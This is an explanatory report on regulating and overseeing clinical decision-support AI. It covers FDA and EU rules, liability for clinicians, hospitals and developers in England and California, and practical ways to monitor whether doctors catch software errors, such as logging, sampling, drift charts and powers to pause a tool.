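A program that recommends a lower drug dose because of poor kidney function might meet the fourth criterion by showing the patient's creatinine and the relevant guideline passage. The doctor can check both and reach the same conclusion. A sepsis score is harder to review, even if the screen lists the readings that raised it.

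The FDA published its current guidance on clinical decision support software in January 2026 to replace the 2022 version. The law firm Cooley's *Automation Bias and Clinical Practice* (2026) dates it to 6 January, while Chen (2026), in *FDA Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Guide*, says a further revision followed on 29 January. National Law Review's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* (2026) notes that the guidance isn't binding.

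The most important change concerns software that gives a single recommendation instead of a list of options. The 2022 guidance treated such software as a device, as FDA Law Blog's *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* explains. Critics, including the Senate health committee's chairman, objected that some of the FDA's conditions had no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026). Under the 2026 version, the FDA does not intend to enforce its device rules against single-recommendation software if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

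This is a promise about enforcement and does not change the legal definition. The insurer Medmarc's *FDA Overhauls Guidance for Clinical Decision Support* notes that the software technically remains a regulated product, so the FDA could change its policy without a new law. The change makes sense where listing alternatives would add nothing useful. But if the record leaves out an allergy, the single recommended antibiotic may be one the patient can't take.

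The sepsis alert would probably remain a device. AGG's *(Don't Fear) the Regulator* explains that software predicting future cardiovascular risk from established clinical data can escape regulation, but software predicting imminent events would be a regulated device. This distinction makes sense because a doctor has little time to review the basis of a warning about the next few hours.

### Oversight as a requirement and as an exemption

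EU law requires human oversight of high-risk AI, while in US law a clinician's ability to review a program's recommendations can exempt it from regulation as a device. Suppose a vendor sells an insulin program that shows the blood results and guideline behind each recommendation. In the EU, the program is likely to be a high-risk medical device, so from 2028 the vendor would have to support oversight and the hospital would have to provide competent overseers. In the US, the program may not count as a device because a doctor can review its reasoning, in which case the FDA doesn't assess it. If the vendor hid the reasoning, the program would become a device in the US, and the EU's requirements would still apply.

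Under the American approach, regulators don't have to approve every electronic version of a guideline, and the clinician's review becomes the main safeguard for software that the FDA hasn't examined. The test concerns what the software is meant to make possible, so a program can pass even if doctors on a busy ward never open the guideline. AMIA considers "clinician checks output" insufficient because clinicians have only limited information when seeing a patient, and it wants organisations to be accountable too.

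The European approach requires both product assessment and oversight, but it can also fail in practice. A vendor can supply a good manual, and a hospital can assign a trained overseer who doesn't have enough time for the work. Complying with either set of rules therefore doesn't show that a doctor can catch a wrong recommendation.

### How a clinician becomes a liability sink

In *Clinicians risk becoming 'liability sinks' for artificial intelligence*, Lawton, Morgan and colleagues (2024) warn that after an error, a clinician may absorb legal liability for software that others designed and installed and that the clinician could not adequately control. The term compares the clinician to a heat sink, which draws unwanted heat away from a machine. Tom Lawton, who heads clinical AI at Bradford's teaching hospitals, described himself as "a potential liability sink" in the paper's declaration of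 interests.

Guidance from the National Health Service in England says that a health professional must make the final decision and may be legally accountable for it. But the clinician may not know that the software works less well for some ethnic groups, and its recommendation may make the clinician doubt a correct judgement. Lawton and colleagues compare the clinician to the driver of a car that drives itself until something goes wrong. In many Tesla collisions, the Autopilot system gave up control less than one second before the first impact, but in countries with fault-based liability the driver may still be liable for the crash.

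An injured patient also has practical reasons to sue the clinician rather than the developer. To sue the developer, the patient must identify a defect in an opaque program and prove that it caused the injury, which requires expensive experts. A claim against the clinician is cheaper and requires less proof of causation. The clinician's employer is usually liable for the clinician's negligence, so the patient can expect to collect any damages awarded.

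Lawton and colleagues also worry about the effect on clinicians. Many feel responsible after an error even when the organisation was at fault, and some develop depression or post-traumatic stress. They often cope partly by learning how to prevent the next error, which is difficult if nobody can explain the software's recommendation. They may decide it is safest to stop using the software.

This argument is about how the law would probably work and is not based on a count of lawsuits. It is strongest for doctors who don't have time to check a recommendation.

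### One missed infection and two doctors

Suppose the 71-year-old woman has sepsis, the night doctor doesn't treat it, and she loses her kidney function. In one version, a nurse calls the doctor because the woman looks ill, but the software gives her a score of 18 and wrongly labels her "low risk". The doctor relies on this and doesn't examine her. In the other, the software correctly alerts the doctor with a score of 41, and the doctor dismisses the alert after a few seconds.

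In England and Wales, a doctor isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have accepted the same decision and their view withstands logical scrutiny. The doctor who followed the low score would need experts willing to say that a reasonable colleague might have relied on it despite the nurse's concern. Such experts would be hard to find today, but finding them could become easier if many hospitals adopt the software. The doctor who dismissed the alert would have to explain why, since the log recorded the warning. The high rate of false alerts would help the doctor's defence, but a note that the wound was clean and the temperature normal would help much more.

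In an NHS hospital, the trust that employs the doctor would normally pay in both versions, but only if the doctor was at fault. The woman could also sue the trust for its own failings, such as poor training or too few night staff. Her claim against the developer would be weaker. Lawton and colleagues explain that the Consumer Protection Act 1987 doesn't seem to treat software as a product unless it comes with hardware. The Act's test for defects also applies at the time of supply, so a fault introduced by a later update may not count. A clinician found liable can ask the developer for a contribution, but must prove that the developer was liable too, and the developer's contract may rule out such claims.

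**California.** A jury would ask whether the doctor used the skill and care of reasonably careful doctors in similar circumstances, so the arguments about the score and the alert would be much the same. Payment would work differently because state law prevents most California hospitals from employing doctors, so a doctor is often an independent contractor with separate insurance. The woman could sue the hospital for its own negligence, or for the doctor's negligence if the hospital had led her to believe that the doctor worked for it. She could also sue the developer, which might argue that software isn't a product, or that its only duty was to warn the doctor.

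Suppose a jury awards an injured patient $1,000,000 for care and lost earnings and $300,000 for suffering, and assigns 50% of the fault to the doctor, 30% to the hospital and 20% to the developer. For suffering, each pays only its own share, so the doctor pays $150,000, the hospital $90,000 and the developer $60,000. The patient can collect the full $1,000,000 from any one of them, who must then try to recover the others' shares. If she sues only the doctor, the doctor's insurer has to seek those shares from the hospital and the developer.

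A California law in force since January 2026 bars anyone who developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defense that the system caused the harm autonomously. The rule covers both doctors and developers, though each can still argue that another party was more at fault.

Under these rules, the legal risk of overriding the software depends on what it recommended. Treating a patient despite a low score carries little risk, because few people sue over an unnecessary course of antibiotics. Dismissing an alert is riskier, because a missed case of sepsis can lead to a large claim and the warning is in the log. A cautious doctor would therefore treat nearly everyone with an alert, including the 120 patients in the earlier example who didn't have sepsis. The pressure to treat is probably greater in California, where doctors often carry their own insurance and malpractice payments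 made on their behalf are recorded in a federal database that hospitals consult. An English doctor is less exposed financially, but the claim still depends on a finding that the doctor was negligent.

### Sharing liability with developers and hospitals

If liability followed control, the doctor on night duty would be less liable than the organisations that chose the threshold, the staffing and the screen. Giorgetti and colleagues favour dividing liability according to what each party contributed. They point out that software that combines data with medical knowledge to make a recommendation does more than an X-ray machine, which only records the patient's condition. But they concede that nobody has settled which factors should count or how to weigh them.

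Helen Smith and Kit Fotheringham propose that clinicians and developers pool the risk by contributing to an insurance scheme that compensates patients for harm involving AI. A scheme with five expected claims a year averaging £400,000, for example, would need £2 million a year plus running costs. If everyone paid the same premium, a careless vendor would pay no more than a careful one. Smith and Fotheringham want actuaries to calculate the premiums, so a vendor with many harmful errors, or a hospital with too few night staff, could be charged more.

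The law could also treat the software as a member of the clinical team, so that a hospital or developer would be responsible for its "conduct" as an employer is for an employee's. A court would then need a standard of care for the software. Lawton and colleagues expect developers to resist the standard of a reasonable clinician, but a developer who did so would be admitting that its product gives worse advice than a doctor.

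The EU reformed product liability in a 2024 directive that treats software as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to put it into national law. The directive should make it easier to sue a developer, though patients will still have to show that the software was defective. It doesn't apply in England and Wales, where Lawton and colleagues want similar reforms.

They would also change the software's role to informing a conversation between clinician and patient, an approach the Shared CAIRE project later tested. The clinician would still be liable for the decision but would make it with more understanding. Developers would be liable for defective information under a reformed product law.

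### The case for leaving liability with the clinician

Omeljančiuk and colleagues argue that a clinician can't transfer accountability to a tool that is incapable of moral judgement. There are also practical reasons to keep the clinician liable. Only someone at the bedside can discover what is missing from the record or wrong in it, and the prospect of a lawsuit gives that person a reason to check. Having a single defendant also means an injured patient doesn't have to work out which of three organisations made the mistake.

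The moral argument against blaming the software still allows the people who built or bought it to be held liable. The prospect of a lawsuit can improve checking only if the doctor has time to check, and it may do little when doctor and software agree, because the doctor then sees no reason to look again. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and others estimating that doctors wrongly accept the software's confirmation of their own mistake in 5% to 30% of decisions.

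A patient can have a single defendant without the clinician bearing all the liability. The hospital could compensate the patient first and then recover a share from the developer, which is easier for the hospital than for an individual doctor because the hospital negotiated the contract and holds the logs. The doctor would still be responsible for carelessness, such as dismissing an alert unread when there was time to examine the patient. To distinguish that doctor from one who had forty alerts and no time, the hospital would need a record of working conditions as well as of the dismissal.

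## Checking in daily use whether clinicians are in control

Hospital software usually logs when a doctor opened a chart and what the doctor ordered. To evaluate control, an auditor needs these records and others that the hospital has to collect deliberately.

### What to record

For the invented sepsis alert, a useful log would contain the following.

| Record | What it can show | What it can miss |
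|---|---|---|
| Output and software version | What was on the screen, and which model produced it | What the software didn't know about the patient |
| Whether the doctor opened it | Whether it could have influenced the decision | Whether the doctor read it properly |
| Judgement before the output | What the doctor would have done unaided | Careless entries made to get past the box |
| Judgement after the output | Whether the doctor changed course | Why |
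| Time spent | Decisions too quick for any check | Checks away from the screen |
| Reason for an override | Recurring faults, such as wrong readings | Reasons that the menu doesn't offer |
| Outcome | Whether the patient turned out to have sepsis | What other treatment would have led to |

*Retrospective Validation of a Resource-Aware Assistive AI Tool*, a paper on software for grading prostate biopsies, recommends keeping most of these records, including whether the pathologist changed the diagnosis after seeing the AI's suggestion. A record of whether anyone opened the output is easy to forget, but it would have explained nearly all of the result in the Berlin kidney trial.

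Accept and dismiss buttons alone can't capture all the ways doctors respond to a recommendation. *Learning from Disagreement* (2026) cites research in which intensive care clinicians ignored, relied on, considered or negotiated an AI system's sepsis recommendations. If the system recommends 500 ml of fluid and the doctor orders 250 ml, the doctor has negotiated, so the log should include both amounts.

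The time a doctor takes to respond to an alert is also hard to interpret. During a ten-minute gap in the log, the doctor may have been examining the patient or seeing a different one. Very short times are more informative, because a doctor who accepts an alert after two seconds has not had time to examine the patient.

*Keeping Medical AI Healthy and Trustworthy* (2025) points out that the outcome may arrive late or never. If the doctor gives antibiotics at once and the woman stays well, the outcome doesn't show whether the drugs worked or she had no infection.

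### Twenty overrides in 400 cases

The override rate is the easiest figure to take from such a log. *Learning from Disagreement* cites published rates of 49% to 96% for drug safety alerts. *Toward AI epidemiology* (2025) proposes that institutions treat a high rate in one type of case as a sign that the AI's recommendations diverge from expert judgement there. A high rate is a good reason to investigate, but it doesn't show whether the clinicians or the AI were right.

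Suppose three departments each get 400 yes-or-no recommendations a month, of which 20 are wrong. Doctors in each department override 20 recommendations, so all three have an override rate of 5%.

| Department | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Errors remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 8 | 12 | 24 |
| C | 0 | 20 | 40 |

Accepting all of the system's advice would have left 20 errors. Doctors in department A avoided all 20, and those in department C ended up with 40. The share of wrong advice that doctors rejected, *r*, is 100% in A, 40% in B and zero in C.

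The override rate also depends on the quality of the alerts. *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting* (2026) notes that frequent, low-quality alerts lead to fatigue and more overrides. If a hospital's override rate falls from 80% to 60%, its alerts may have improved, or its doctors may have stopped questioning them.

### How many errors an auditor needs to see

In department B, doctors caught 8 of the 20 wrong recommendations, or 40%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 22% to 61%. If the doctors caught 12 of 20 the next month, the improvement could easily be luck.

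Over a year at the same rate, doctors would catch 96 of 240 errors, and the interval would narrow to between 34% and 46%. But a yearly average can hide a decline. Doctors who caught 60% of errors in the first six months and 20% in the last six would also average 40%. Hospitals that use the same tool in similar wards could pool their figures and get an answer sooner.

This assumes somebody knows which 20 recommendations were wrong. Reviewing only the overrides would reveal the 8 good overrides and the 12 bad ones, but not the 12 wrong recommendations that doctors accepted. Reviewing all 400 cases, at ten minutes each, would take an expert about 67 hours a month. Habli, Sujan and Lawton (2024), in *Moving beyond the AI sales pitch*, observe that clinicians who check every output repeat much of the work they would have done without the tool. An auditor who checked every output would repeat that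 work again.

A quicker plan is to review all 20 overrides and a random 100 of the 380 acceptances, which takes 20 hours. The sample would contain about three wrong recommendations. Since each sampled acceptance represents 3.8, the auditor would estimate that doctors had missed about 11, and that *r* was about 41%. But by chance the sample might contain only one wrong recommendation, which would put *r* at 68%, or five, which would put it at 30%. Expert review therefore also has to run for many months. The auditor can make the estimate more precise for the same hours of review by sampling more heavily where errors are likely, such as two-second acceptances, and correcting for this in the calculation. The reviewers should first judge each case without seeing the AI's output, because it may mislead them as well.

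Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) argue in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that monitoring should use formal statistical tests that need few expert-checked cases. They describe current monitoring as often manual, sporadic and reactive, and cite a review in which only 9% of FDA-registered AI healthcare tools had a plan for surveillance after deployment.

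### Planted test cases

If the hospital plants the errors itself, it knows which recommendations are wrong. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026), which is about people who review the work of AI agents, cites airport security as a precedent. The US Transportation Security Administration projects fake weapons onto screeners' live X-ray feeds and measures how often the screeners spot them. Twenty planted errors a month would add up to 240 a year. They would also double the number of wrong recommendations in a department like B, which might make its doctors more watchful than usual.

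A fictitious weapon may delay a traveller for a minute, but a false low sepsis score could delay a patient's antibiotics, and a false high score could lead to drugs she doesn't need. Even if the software revealed the test before any order took effect, the doctor would have spent time on a false score, and the patient has not agreed to the test. Doctors who know that some alerts are fake may also start to doubt the real ones. These are strong reasons never to attach a planted error to a patient under treatment.

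In radiology, a hospital can run a safer test by adding an old, anonymized scan with a known diagnosis and a wrong AI mark to the reading list. It should reveal the test as soon as the radiologist signs the report, and the software must keep that report from reaching any ward. Radiologists should know that such tests happen, but not which scans are tests. The tests take up reading time, so a hospital with a long queue of real scans should run few of them.

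A night doctor can't examine the patient in an old record, so wards would have to test doctors in simulations, where planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than real ones. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (2026) suggests monthly drills in which clinicians plan treatment with the AI switched off. These drills would help detect deskilling, but they don't measure whether a clinician rejects wrong advice.

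### When the patients or the software change

A hospital can lose control of a tool even if nobody changes the tool. Piatek's *Study of 24 U.S. hospitals shows onset of COVID-19 led to spike* describes how this happened with the older version of Epic's sepsis model during the first wave of the pandemic. Hospitals had cancelled planned operations and had 35% fewer patients, but those who remained were sicker, and the number of daily alerts rose by 43%, which more than doubled the alerts per patient. A doctor who had ten minutes for each alert before the pandemic would have had seven, even with no other new work. Nurses at Michigan Medicine reported that the alerts had become untenable, and the hospital paused them.

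Slower changes can matter as much. Michigan Medicine's *Epic sepsis model’s ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, across nine hospitals, the model did worse where more patients had sepsis, cancer or several diseases at once. A hospital that opens a cancer ward should therefore test its alert again, even if the software hasn't changed.

Software updates can make old settings wrong. Michigan Medicine used an alert threshold of 6 with the older model. For the second version, Wong and colleagues calculated that a threshold of 14 would catch 60% of sepsis cases at the University of Michigan. A hospital that installed the new version but kept its old threshold could overwhelm its doctors with alerts.

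An update that makes the tool more accurate leaves fewer errors for doctors to catch. If they keep overriding correct advice at their usual rate, the harm may now outweigh the benefit of the errors they catch. The hospital would have to retest how doctors use the tool as well as the model itself.

*Operationalizing AI-Enabled Cardiovascular Biomarkers* lists events that should trigger a reassessment:

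- a new version of the software
- a change in the data that feed it, or a new device that supplies them
- a shift in the patient population
- a redesigned workflow

It also recommends that the hospital keep its own record of which version is running rather than rely on the vendor. *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* recommends that hospitals approve each update against criteria set in advance and be able to return to the previous version. For a sepsis alert, the hospital could run the new version silently alongside the old one and compare their alerts before any doctor sees the new scores.

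Gradual drift has no such event to trigger a test, so someone has to watch the figures continuously. A machine-learned alert for shingles vaccination, in use in early 2019, came with daily logs and weekly reports. As *Development, Implementation, and Evaluation of a Personalized Machine Learning Algorithm* explains, staff could trace an unusual number of alerts to the underlying patient data.

### Monitoring at two NHS trusts and at Stanford

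In *Federated artificial intelligence monitoring service (FAMOS)*, Luis, Scarsbrook and colleagues (2026) tested a platform that monitors both the software and its users. They installed it at two large NHS trusts alongside two commercial programs for reading chest X-rays. They used old X-rays, so no patient's care depended on the results.

Part of the platform uses a cumulative sum chart to check for drift. For each X-ray, a formula uses the patient's age and sex to predict how likely the AI is to report a given finding. The chart compares the possibility that the AI is behaving as before with the possibility that the odds of a positive report have doubled. If the predicted chance is 10%, a positive report raises the total by ln(2/1.1), or about 0.60, and a negative one lowers it by ln(1.1), or about 0.10. In the usual form of the chart, the total can't fall below zero. If the AI still reports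 the finding 10% of the time, the falls outweigh the rises. If the odds have doubled, the rate is 18% and the total climbs until it crosses a limit. Luis and colleagues used 5,000 simulated runs to set the limit so that a false alarm would occur in about 5% of them.

For most findings, the AI's behaviour remained stable. That doesn't show it was accurate, because the chart would also stay flat if the AI reported pneumonia in the same share of patients but in the wrong ones. The charts cover only one trust, because the platform kept its raw data for 30 days and the researchers collected the other trust's data too late.

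To study the users, Luis and colleagues ran ten sessions over three months with four readers at each trust. In each session, the readers accepted or rejected the AI's findings on 18 X-rays, choosing a reason from a short list when they rejected a result. Agreement with the AI stayed level at one trust and rose at the other, and the researchers take the rise as a possible sign of growing automation bias.

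It could also be a sign of learning, as readers may have come to understand what the program meant by its findings and stopped rejecting correct ones. The study didn't compare the decisions with correct diagnoses, so it can't distinguish learning from automation bias. Including known wrong results in the early and late sessions would have helped, since accepting more of them later would point to automation bias. Some of the researchers work for Newton's Tree, the company behind the platform, but they are appropriately cautious about these results and present the platform as an early-warning system.

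*Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care* (Keyes, Callahan and colleagues, 2025) describes the framework Stanford Health Care uses to monitor AI tools in live use. Its three parts check whether a system runs without faults, remains accurate as care changes, and still benefits clinicians and patients. Each tool's plan names the measurements, the dates for reviewing them, the person who must act and what that person must do. Naming the person and the action is the most useful part for control, because monitoring does not protect anyone if nobody has to act on the results. The framework has no separate part for whether doctors catch a tool's errors, though this would fit under benefit. Keyes and colleagues warn that monitoring is costly for hospitals with few resources, and that people in a large organisation may define success differently.

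### Who can switch the tool off

The Institute for Healthcare Improvement (IHI) reports that some organisations make a clinical lead, a data scientist and an IT specialist jointly responsible for each model. These three have the knowledge to run the monitoring, but an auditor who had no part in choosing the tool should check their work and have direct access to the logs. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) similarly separates the people who correct single outputs from those who watch for patterns across many cases and those who enforce rules and contracts.

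An auditor who can only write reports may have to leave a faulty alert running until the next board meeting. A better rule would let the auditor or the senior clinician on duty pause the tool at once, and let the board decide whether to restart it. Pausing could also harm patients, because the sepsis alert in the earlier example caught 24 of 40 cases, and without it nurses would have to find those patients by other means. *Towards a framework for evaluating the safety, acceptability and efficacy of AI* (2021) asks for a definition of failure and a plan for removing the tool safely, which would also apply if the vendor went out of business. Where monitoring is impossible, it suggests licences that expire unless the tool is validated again.

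Baptist Health South Florida dropped an AI "care navigator" meant to direct patients to the right kind of care, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *The AI tools that health systems retired in ’25*. Fewer than 100 patients a month used it, and in 90% of cases it suggested urgent or emergency care when something else was more suitable. The navigator advised patients directly, so the hospital could not have found the problem by tracking clinicians' overrides. It had to look at how many people used the tool and whether the advice was right.

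Many organisations don't know how often their tools are wrong. The patient safety organisation ECRI (2026) surveyed 124 people, mostly safety, quality and compliance managers. In the past year, 31% had encountered an AI output that they believed was incorrect or misleading, and 35% were unsure whether they had. Nine percent said an AI error had reached a patient or affected a decision. ECRI now collects reports of such errors from across the United States, and these reports could reveal a fault that each hospital sees only once.

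### Monitoring the tool or the doctor

Monitoring takes staff time, and IHI says that most health systems lack the people and money to do it comprehensively. Entering a first judgement for all 400 recommendations, at 30 seconds each, would take doctors more than three hours a month. Asking for one in a random fifth of cases would reduce this to 40 minutes. The hospital could also ask for reasons in a random sample of both acceptances and overrides, so that overriding doesn't take more work than accepting. *Artificial Intelligence in Gynecology and Obstetrics* calls for records that allow someone to reconstruct a decision, without "indiscriminate defensive documentation".

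The log also shows how quickly each doctor works and how often each disagrees with the software, so a manager could use it to rank them. Doctors who knew this might leave alerts open to look thorough, or match their colleagues' override rate, and the log would no longer show how they really decide.

The ranking would also be mostly noise. If ten doctors share department B's 400 recommendations equally, each sees two wrong ones a month, or 24 a year. For a doctor who catches about 40% of them, the interval after a full year still runs from roughly 23% to 60%, about as wide as the interval for the whole department after one month. This uncertainty and fairness are both reasons to report results by department and show individual figures only to the doctor concerned. A doctor who accepts hundreds of alerts within two seconds each might be an exception, but even then someone should check the workload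 before blaming the doctor.

Hospitals could write these limits into a staff agreement that states who may see individual records, for how long, and whether managers may use them in disciplinary cases. Doctors also have reason to keep some of the records, because a log of their workload could help defend them after a missed case.
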